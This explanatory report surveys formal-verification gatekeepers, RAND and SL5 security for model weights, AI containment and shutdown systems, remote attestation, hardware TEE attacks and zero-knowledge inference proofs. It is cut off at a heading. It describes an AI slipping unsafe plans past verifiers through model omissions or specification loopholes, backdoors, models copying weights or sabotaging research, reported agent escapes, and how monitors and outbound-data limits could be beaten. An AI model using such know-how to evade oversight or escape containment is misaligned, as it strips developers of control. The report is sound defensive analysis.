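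A different method estimates the risk from logs of past behaviour. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses the logs to calculate an upper limit on the probability that an agent reaches an unsafe state when a "shield" restricts which actions it can take. The limit has a small, chosen chance of being wrong because the logs are unrepresentative. It applies to any agent behind the shield, so a company can install a newer AI model without repeating the calculation. The method assumes, among other things, that engineers know which outcomes each action can have, even if they don't know how likely each one is.

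A gatekeeper offers less protection when AI also writes the world model or the specification. An AI system trying to get an unsafe plan approved could leave heatwaves out of the model, and every certificate would still pass verification. Ammann's programme is developing tools that help people find such omissions by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. She considers it an open question how much the approach still depends on AI systems being aligned and reliable.

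The specification can also leave a loophole. If it refers to the thermometer reading instead of the medicines' temperature, the cheapest approved controller might cool only the air around the thermometer. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, by which a measure tends to stop being a good one when people or AI systems aim for it. They conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if a capable AI system is optimising against it.

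### Is proof the only way to control very capable AI?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would require proofs throughout the economy. Powerful computers would run only "proof-carrying code", which comes with a proof that it meets the computer's specification. Physical machines would operate under "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action meets the rules before the machine carries it out. If terrorists tried to use AI to make and release a virus, they would need a proof of safety to operate the AI that designs molecules, the chips it runs on, the machine that synthesises DNA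 and the drones that spread the virus. The plan would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI, partly on the basis of Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem shows that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer also has a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable attacker may find.

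If a program on a single computer, considered in isolation, is safe, then a proof of its safety exists, but it might be too long for anyone to find. A program with only 300 bits of memory can have 2^300 states. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that any checker that is always right about such programs needs roughly that many steps for some of them. Failure to find a proof is therefore poor evidence that a program has a flaw.

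Pérez-Acle proves that, for programs with unlimited memory, no gatekeeper relying on checkable certificates can admit every safe program without also admitting some unsafe ones. For any gatekeeper that never admits an unsafe program, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and does something forbidden if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and do something forbidden, so the gatekeeper would have admitted an unsafe program. So no such certificate exists, and the program searches forever without doing anything forbidden. It is therefore safe, but the gatekeeper can never admit it.

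This does little to weaken the practical case for gatekeepers, because a gatekeeper can reject some safe programs and still be useful. It needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the problem comes mainly from programs designed to cause it. Developers can instead require AI systems to write programs in a form that is easy to prove safe.

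Tegmark and Omohundro suspect that only an AGI could convert everything it has learned into the verified programs they want to run instead of neural networks, and they note that it may be too late by then. Tegmark describes a very small success in which an automated tool extracted a Python program from a neural network that had learned to add numbers. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. A language model's knowledge is much less tidy than addition. Tegmark nevertheless wants governments to ban AGI that lacks at least a quantitative safety bound, as they ban the sale of drugs without one.

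### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Sceptics mostly accept that proofs about software work. But they object that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered viruses and mass manipulation, involve human bodies and minds, and that nobody has a world model of either that could support a proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but keeps it from overstating what is known. They also point out that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an engineer who reads the assumption "|w| ≤ 1" can ask whether it holds during a heatwave.

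Another of their replies is less convincing. They argue that AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, and can adjust it along the way, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan, including those nobody has thought of. An attacker can therefore succeed with a less complete world model than the proof requires.

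#### People

Listing everything a person might do works for a cold-store door, but it can make useful systems impossible to approve. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 14 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly and brakes hard. If the world model allows a pedestrian to step out at any distance, a proof that the car never hits anyone is possible only if the car never moves.

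Engineers therefore have to limit what pedestrians can do in the model, and real pedestrians may break those limits. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a set of ranked rules for self-driving cars, which would apply in specified traffic scenarios. Monitors would watch for conditions outside those scenarios and hand control to a backup system that relies on fewer assumptions and offers weaker guarantees. This is a sensible way to build a safer car, but passengers told it is "provably safe" will probably expect a stronger guarantee than this.

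Safety is harder to specify for conversation. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that specifications are easier to write for systems with narrow tasks than for general-purpose assistants.

#### Biology and its starting conditions

If a DNA synthesis machine needed a proof that each sequence was harmless, the world model would have to predict the sequence's effects on the whole human body. The sequence might encode a virus, or it might be dangerous only once someone inserts it into a human cell. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a stripped-down genome. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares demanding such proofs to asking for a thousand years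 of progress in microbiology.

Advocates can reply with a much simpler specification: a provable contract could check a cryptographic signature, so that the machine makes only sequences that a biosafety committee has approved. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Both ideas seem feasible and useful, but neither proves that an approved sequence is harmless, and a list of known pathogens doesn't cover new ones. Experts still have to judge what is dangerous, and the proof ensures only that the machine follows their decision.

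Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of the cells the molecule meets, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote. Measuring that state in detail is a huge task. In 2024, researchers from Google and Harvard published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

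The footnote's answer is to infer the starting conditions from observations and allow cautiously for what remains unknown. A proof doesn't need exact data. The cold-store proof, for example, requires only that the error starts between −2 and 2. But for a human body, a range wide enough to be certain would include people whom almost any drug could harm, so a gatekeeper that used it would refuse nearly everything.

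AI may eventually help build better models. Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted in 2023 that AI would transform theorem proving. But this is only weak evidence that good models of biology will soon follow, because better proofs do not provide the missing measurements of human cells.

#### Checking what is actually running

A laboratory that buys a DNA synthesiser with a safety proof also needs to know that the proof applies to the machine it received. The manufacturer could have made a mistake or added a backdoor, and checking every part might mean taking the machine apart. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer it runs on at all.

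Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, so that an altered machine can no longer pass as genuine. They want a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but list this among the unsolved problems. Such a proof would need its own world model, covering drills, lasers, temperature changes and anything else an attacker might use.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system that lets developers prove cryptographically that a particular open-source safety filter ran when an agent produced a response. The paper warns against advertising this as proof of safety, since the filter can run as promised and still miss something harmful.

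### ARIA changes course

ARIA set up Safeguarded AI partly to show that gatekeepers work in practice. Dalrymple directed the programme before Ammann, who wrote in a May 2026 thesis that its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. ARIA invited proposals for applications such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

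The plan included £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. Dalrymple cancelled the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many abilities he wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. He also thought he would probably have selected none of the applicants. The £18 million went instead to the programme's open-source verification tools.

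In a further change, the programme is concentrating on making society more resilient to AI because, according to Ammann's thesis, international agreement on gatekeepers now seems less likely to come in time. Ammann also reports that rapid progress has disproved an assumption behind the original applications, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers no protection against an AI system that someone runs without one.

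The programme's applications are now mainly in cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, but the first-round projects can run to completion. A funding call that closed in July 2026 was for teams to verify security-critical components and for other teams to test those components by attacking them. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Equipment in these systems often communicates over the internet instead of the dedicated wires it once used.

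ARIA's programme will now test proofs about physical systems on fewer systems than it had planned, and it ends in late 2027. None of this shows that such proofs don't work, and ARIA doesn't give that as a reason for the change.

Ammann's account of the programme mentions no finished application in energy, logistics or control. The one project it describes in some detail, SAILS, aims to make pharmaceutical supply chains more reliable. The team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. It is still building and testing its tools with industrial partners.

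*Controllable AI* (2026) argues that regulators could use certificates alongside benchmark scores, because a certificate states the conditions under which it can fail. But the certificates it describes mostly cover a single feature or layer of an AI model, and it treats extending them to a full system as future work.

Aviation offers an older and more complete example, a 2015 analysis of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Researchers proved which instructions to climb or descend are safe in a mathematical model of two approaching aircraft, and compared these with the instructions the system gives. The comparison revealed problems, which they studied further in simulation. Their model assumes that the aircraft responds correctly to each instruction and has no mechanical fault.

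## Protecting model weights and AI data centres

Proofs and gatekeepers do not constrain a stolen copy of a model, so developers also have to protect the weights. Preventing theft mostly requires ordinary security, such as guarded buildings, vetted staff and networks with few connections. Formal verification can strengthen a few of the most important parts of that security.

### What attackers want

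Model weights attract thieves because they are the product of very expensive training. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals such a model has to pay only for the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words. A leak cannot be reversed, and by 2024 one, arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked.

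An attacker might instead want a company's training methods, which would help them build new models. Or they might want to tamper with a model, for example by poisoning its training data or hiding a backdoor that makes it misbehave when it receives a secret signal.

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works on protecting AI models from the most capable states. In *Security* (2025), she argues that sabotage will matter even if Chinese companies catch up with American ones and have less reason to steal from them. Her reason is that once AI systems do much of the AI research, progress could speed up so much that a company might never recover from a few weeks of disruption.

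### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at a model's weights. These include exploiting unpatched software, bribing an employee, picking up stray radio signals from a computer, and a military takeover of the building. Some attacks are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Strong protection against one attack does not make up for weak protection against another. For example, good encryption is little help if someone has left a less secure copy of the weights elsewhere.

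RAND also divides attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level for each class. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login; a log of who uses sensitive files |
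| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult; approval by several people for sensitive actions; two independent layers of security |
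| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data; processors that keep the weights protected while using them; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; formal verification of key hardware; eight independent layers |

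SL2 does not cover insiders, which is a large gap because a single employee with access can do more damage than a skilled outsider. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that can "likely" stop most of the attacks it is meant for. For SL5, the highest level, RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim this.

The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but not on those for SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3's measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Public evidence can't resolve this disagreement, because most operations by those states never become public. The lists of measures for the upper levels are therefore informed proposals that nobody has tested as a whole.

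### The SL5 Standard

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* what a company would have to prepare to make it possible. Their task force, which includes security engineers from leading AI companies, wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

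The first draft, from March 2026, has 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, staff security and supply chains. Each control takes a requirement from a widely used American government catalogue and adds guidance for AI. SL5 would need many more controls, but the draft concentrates on those that take years to prepare, which mostly concern buildings, chips and staff.

The protected rooms in an AI data centre follow rules that American intelligence agencies use for their secret facilities. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, people enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. The computers that hold the weights stand in racks that reduce radio signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power, because these signals can reveal what a computer is processing. Builders need to include most of the shielding from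 the start, because adding it to a finished data centre is much harder.

The chips that run the model must keep the weights secret even from the host computer, and must run only programs with an approved digital signature. Designers have to build in these features before manufacturing begins. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer some of this protection, but they rely partly on the host computer's processor, and commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks on the chip.

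**Staff.** Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The company screens them again every 13 months. But a private employer cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues say companies may need government help. They are also unsure how much assurance a building's certificate provides when the company's own security chief issues it.

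The SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each of which occupies a single building and runs only tested and signed programs. Researchers and AI models that do research can try out new code elsewhere on the network, on machines with limited privileges. This preserves some of the freedom research needs, but work that requires direct access to the weights must still follow the enclave's strict rules.

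### Limits on outgoing data

A model is useful only if its answers can leave the enclave, and a thief could try to send the weights out the same way. The standard therefore requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave. If the weights take up S bytes and the limit is r bytes per second, sending them all out takes at least S/r seconds.

The draft doesn't set a limit, but suppose it is 100 kilobytes per second and the weights take up 1 terabyte. Copying them would then take 10^12 / 10^5 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, even if the thief used the whole connection and nobody noticed. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

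| Situation | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| Limit of 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days |
| Same limit, but the thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size | 29 days |
| Same limit, but the thief must hide in a tenth of the traffic | 3.2 years |
| No limit, on an ordinary one-gigabit connection | 2.2 hours |

Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and hardly noticeable in legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The disruption depends on what the company uses the model for. At about six bytes per word, a limit of 100 kilobytes per second allows 1.4 billion words a day. That is plenty for a company's own researchers, but it is only about 2.9 million answers of 500 words each, too few for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer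 leaves the enclave.

The limit causes more trouble for companies that train one model in several data centres. The sites must exchange updates that can be as large as the weights, and each exchange could take months under the limit. The draft requires staff to carry transfers this large between enclaves on encrypted drives, which it says may make training across several sites impractical.

A limit of this kind also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. An attacker can still collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them, and those answers may amount to far less data than the weights.

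### Why know-how is harder to protect

A few hundred lines of code, perhaps 10 kilobytes, would leave the same enclave in a tenth of a second. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's scheme to this kind of secret, defining "algorithmic insights" as new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper.

The extended scheme has 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including reading someone's screen over their shoulder, drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation, and learning them from former employees. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods also exist in documents, chat messages, laptops and people's memories. Many engineers need these methods for their daily work. Some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to explain in casual conversation. Experts told RAND that this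 was true of the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer.

Training methods can be worth more than any single model because a thief can use them to build every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. But unlike stolen weights, which are ready to use, a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train a model.

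The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them. At the second of the five "insight security levels", teams avoid sharing sensitive research with people who don't need it. At the fourth, each compartment has its own encryption, and the company plants false information to trace leaks and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and employees may have to live on site.

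These rules would slow research, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Thiergart had already warned in 2025 that government-style compartments would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about the physical measures. Those from intelligence agencies mostly thought them essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. However, a company could reserve the strictest rules for a few methods, or aim for SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its insights.

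### What companies promise and the law requires

AI companies do not usually say which of RAND's levels they meet, so outsiders have to estimate them. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) was more pessimistic and said that no company met SL3. Neither estimate rests on a published audit, and both are more than a year old, so the laboratories may have improved since.

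The companies' own frameworks mostly link security to a model's capabilities. In its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Models with "Critical" capabilities also require safeguards during development. Nevo, who also worked on both RAND reports, objects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical attacks significantly more likely. Nevo also notes that Google DeepMind's framework at that time called for only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

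Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had strengthened security for its most capable model, including early limits on outgoing data. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The older criticisms may therefore not apply to current practice.

Nevo gives two reasons why companies invest too little in security. First, they bear only part of the harm from weak security. For example, if a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a war, the developer's profits do not suffer in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind competitors that don't.

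State laws address this only partly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain in a published framework how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to this law and the European Union's AI Act.

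New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state sets a minimum security level. The laws make it easier to hold companies to their promises, but a company can still promise much less than SL5.

### Containing the model itself

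A data centre may also have to stop its own AI systems from escaping. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself or sabotage research as a new kind of insider, and expect many of the defences against foreign states to work against it too. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their intended confines more than once. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes the slow response to one of these escapes.

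In November, OpenAI announced stricter safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now trains models in environments without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a model's output anywhere in the company's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models' output also stops.

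The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic monitor triggers the shutdown. An unrestricted one-gigabit connection can send about 4 gigabytes in 35 seconds, less than half a percent of a one-terabyte model, but it can send the whole model in two and a half hours. A fast shutdown therefore protects the weights only if the problem is detected quickly, while a hardware limit on outgoing data works even if nobody notices the problem. Thiergart thinks strong containment could only delay the escape of an AI system far more intelligent than people, since no design would hold it indefinitely.

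### Is SL5 achievable, and would it slow research?

Supporters of SL5 concede that no facility today could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states, but they are not aiming for perfect security. Thiergart said in 2025 that the effort was about three years late but could still succeed, and that it would in any case make attacks require far more resources. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that SL5 is out of reach, because even a determined state has a limited number of teams and must choose its targets.

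Nevo's answer to the worry that SL5 would slow research is "optionality". The government and AI companies would develop the tools and facilities now, but switch to SL5 only if a model became important enough to national security. Nevo proposes starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. The government would then build full-scale facilities, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and companies would help operate them. Until the switch, researchers could work much as they do now.

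This only postpones the slowdown. After the switch, researchers would have to work in windowless rooms, wait for approval to run new code near the weights, and send large files by courier. The competition that Nevo blames for weak security would also discourage any company from switching first, so a government might have to require the switch, or the leading companies might have to agree to switch together. Six months is also a long time if a company realises late that it needs to switch, since a thief with a fast connection could copy the weights in hours.

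The task force has tried to reduce the burden on researchers. Government clearances are too slow for AI companies, and many of their engineers are not American citizens, so the standard uses a private clearance system. Few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert, so the standard also allows protected offices in cities such as San Francisco, with encrypted links to the data centre.

It's less clear how a company could meet SL5 and keep serving customers. RAND thought in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and Thiergart has asked whether an SL5 facility could answer users' questions. SL5 is mainly useful for models that automate AI research inside the company, which would be valuable even without outside customers.

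### Which parts could be formally verified

The device that limits outgoing data is a good candidate for proof because its job is simple. Suppose it has an allowance of up to 100,000 bytes. It adds 100,000 bytes to this allowance every second, discarding any excess, and subtracts one for each byte it sends. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops sending. The invariant is that the allowance always lies between 0 and 100,000. Over T seconds, the device can therefore send at most the initial 100,000 bytes plus 100,000 for each second, or 100,000 × (T + 1) bytes.

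This holds for any pattern of traffic, whether it comes from a researcher, a thief or the model itself. But the proof assumes that the device's clock is accurate and that data has no other way out. Someone still has to inspect the cables and search people at the door. Other parts of the facility divide in a similar way:

| Part | What a proof could show | What people and the building must ensure |
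|---|---|---|
| Encryption between buildings | The program matches the published standard. | The keys stay secret. |
| Operating system kernel | One program cannot read another's memory without permission. | Staff grant the right permissions. |
| Software that controls access to the weights | Nobody gets access without approval from two authorised accounts. | The owners of the accounts are not working together for an attacker. |
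| Memory protection on the AI chip | The design never lets the host computer read protected memory. | The factory builds the chip as designed, and nobody opens it. |
| Screening of incoming data | No file enters without passing the screening program. | Reviewers recognise poisoned data that the program misses. |

Some of these proofs are clearly feasible. Microsoft and Apple have already verified important cryptographic code, and seL4 is a verified kernel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include verified cryptography at their fourth level and verified system software at their fifth.

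The programs that run on the AI chips are harder to secure. One approved program might copy data into the area for finished answers, and another might send out whatever is in that area. Each is safe in normal use, but an attacker who controls the host computer could run them in an order that sends out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest allowing only combined programs that have been verified not to leak data, whether run alone or together. The specification needs care because every useful answer reveals a little about the weights, so a rule that no information about them may leave would stop the model from answering at all.

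A leading laboratory's code can run to billions of lines, according to Nevo, so verifying all of it is not realistic. The standard therefore keeps software inside the enclaves to a minimum, which leaves less to verify. However, 12 of RAND's 38 attack vectors involve physical access or human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. A company has to deal with these mainly through guards, walls and careful hiring.

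## Proving to outsiders which model or program ran

A well-guarded data centre also shuts out people with good reasons to ask what it is running. A customer who pays for a large model wants to know that the replies don't come from a cheaper one. A regulator that has approved one model wants evidence that the company isn't serving another. Rival states that agree to limit AI training would want to check each other's compliance. None of them can have a copy of the weights, and the prompts often contain other people's private data.

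A model's replies are poor evidence of which model produced them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists substitutions that save a provider money and that customers can't detect from the text if they are rare. These include using a smaller model, rounding weights to fewer digits, shortening the conversation history, reducing hidden reasoning, and reusing an old answer to a similar request. Outside evaluators also can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.

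A provider can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, a short number that changes completely if any weight changes. But a dishonest provider could publish the fingerprint of one model and run another, so outsiders also need evidence that ties the fingerprint to a particular computation. A chip's signature or a mathematical proof can provide this evidence.

### Remote attestation, step by step

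Remote attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which program it is running, checkable from outside. Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a model on a cloud company's server, but only if the server runs a particular program that deletes the records after answering. The exchange has four steps:

1. The hospital picks a long random number, the challenge, and sends it to the server.
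2. The server supplies its measurement, a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. During start-up, the server fingerprints each piece of software before running it. If m is the measurement so far and s is the next piece, the new measurement is H(m, s), where H is a one-way function. The program can add the weights in the same way.
3. The chip signs the measurement, the challenge and an encryption key that the program has just created. It signs with a secret key that it never reveals to any software outside its protected parts.
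4. The hospital checks that the manufacturer has certified the chip's key, that the signature is valid, that the challenge is the one it sent, and that the measurement is the one it expects. It then encrypts the records so that only the holder of the program's new key can read them.

Without the challenge, the cloud company could record a report while running the right program and replay it later. The formula in the second step only allows additions to m, so a malicious program that loads late can't erase the record of what loaded before it.

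The hospital also has to know which fingerprint to expect. It can't tell from the fingerprint what the program does, so someone has to read the source code, compile it and confirm that the result has the same fingerprint.

Attestation identifies the software but not where the server is. The encryption key in the third step is there to stop the company from showing the hospital a report from one machine while the records go to another, but this protection is hard to get right. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard method for encrypting web connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the data to a compromised machine. The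 flaw affected real systems, including one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

### Protected environments on AI chips

An attestation report would be little use if the cloud company could change the program or read the records afterwards. Servers prevent this with a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the people who run the server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a typical arrangement for AI. Intel's processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operator never has, and Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. The links between the chips are also encrypted.

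The weights are stored unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the chip reads them so often that decrypting them each time would be too slow, so the hardware only controls which programs may read them.

The slowdown used to be a common objection to these environments, but it is now small for most uses. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found that a model produced 4–8% less text per second on Nvidia's H100 chips. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. Training on eight B200s lost 10–13% of its speed because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data.

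Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending commands to the GPU, since encryption adds at least 12 microseconds to each one. In one test, a single step of text generation took about 181 commands, and protection lengthened it from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the researchers bundled the commands so the GPU received them all at once, the increase was only 4%. Bundling doesn't help a server that keeps loading different models, because the server has to encrypt and decrypt all the weights each time. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* that such a server handled 45–70% more work with protection switched off.

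#### Attacks by someone who can touch the server

Researchers have repeatedly broken these environments with cheap devices that sit between a server's processor and its memory. In 2025, a team at KU Leuven extracted sensitive data from protected cloud servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros. Later that year, SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech had developed TEE.fail, an attack that recovers secret keys from Intel and AMD environments, including the keys that sign attestation reports. Attackers can use those keys to defeat Nvidia's protection as well.

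The latest attack, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), uses a device that makes some memory updates disappear, so the program continues with old data. This works because the processor can decrypt what it finds in memory but can't tell whether it is up to date. The attacker doesn't need to read any encrypted data. On Intel servers, the researchers used the attack to forge attestation reports.

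AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the product's scope.

How much physical attacks matter depends on who is under suspicion. A hospital that uses a large cloud company mostly worries about hackers and curious employees, few of whom could install a device in the right server unnoticed. But a regulator checking an AI company, or a state checking a rival, suspects the party that owns the servers and can take as long as it needs to attack them. That party needs to extract only one key to sign reports about programs that never ran. The manufacturer can cancel a stolen key, but only after discovering the theft. For these uses, attestation also needs inspectors, cameras or seals that the owner doesn't control.

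### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the provider first publishes a commitment C, a fingerprint that fixes the weights W. For a prompt x and reply y, the provider then proves that it knows weights that match C and satisfy y = f_W(x), where f_W is the calculation the model performs. The customer learns nothing more about W and doesn't have to trust any chip.

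Many systems make the commitment with a tree of fingerprints. The provider divides the weights into blocks, fingerprints each block, then fingerprints the results in pairs until one fingerprint is left. To show that a block belongs to the commitment, the provider discloses the block and one neighbouring fingerprint at each level, which comes to 30 fingerprints for a billion blocks. Zero-knowledge systems add random masking so that the opened values don't reveal the weights.

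#### Checking without repeating the work

The method is practical because checking a calculation can take far fewer steps than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B takes about n³ multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed answer C′, the customer can pick a random list r of n numbers and test whether A(Br) = C′r, which takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

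For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider claims that the last number is 51. If the customer picks r = (1, 3), then Br = (23, 31) and A(Br) = (85, 193). Multiplying the claimed product by r gives (85, 196), which exposes the error. The check would miss this error only if the second number in r were 0, which is very unlikely if the customer picks at random from billions of numbers.

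This test still requires the customer to have A and B. Real systems avoid that by representing the tables as polynomials. A procedure called sumcheck reduces a claim about the whole multiplication to a claim about the weights' polynomial at one random point, and the provider proves that the value it gives at that point matches the commitment. This almost always catches a false claim, because two different polynomials agree at only a tiny share of the possible points. The provider obtains the random points by fingerprinting everything it has already claimed, so it can't choose convenient ones, and anyone can check the proof later.

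Overflow can break these proofs, as it broke Bentley's binary search. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that does its arithmetic modulo 2,130,706,433, so that number counts as zero. If nothing limited the size of the numbers, a dishonest provider could pass off a sum of 2,130,706,438 as 5. Solberg therefore proves a bound on the size of both sides of every equation.

#### From 14 hours to seconds

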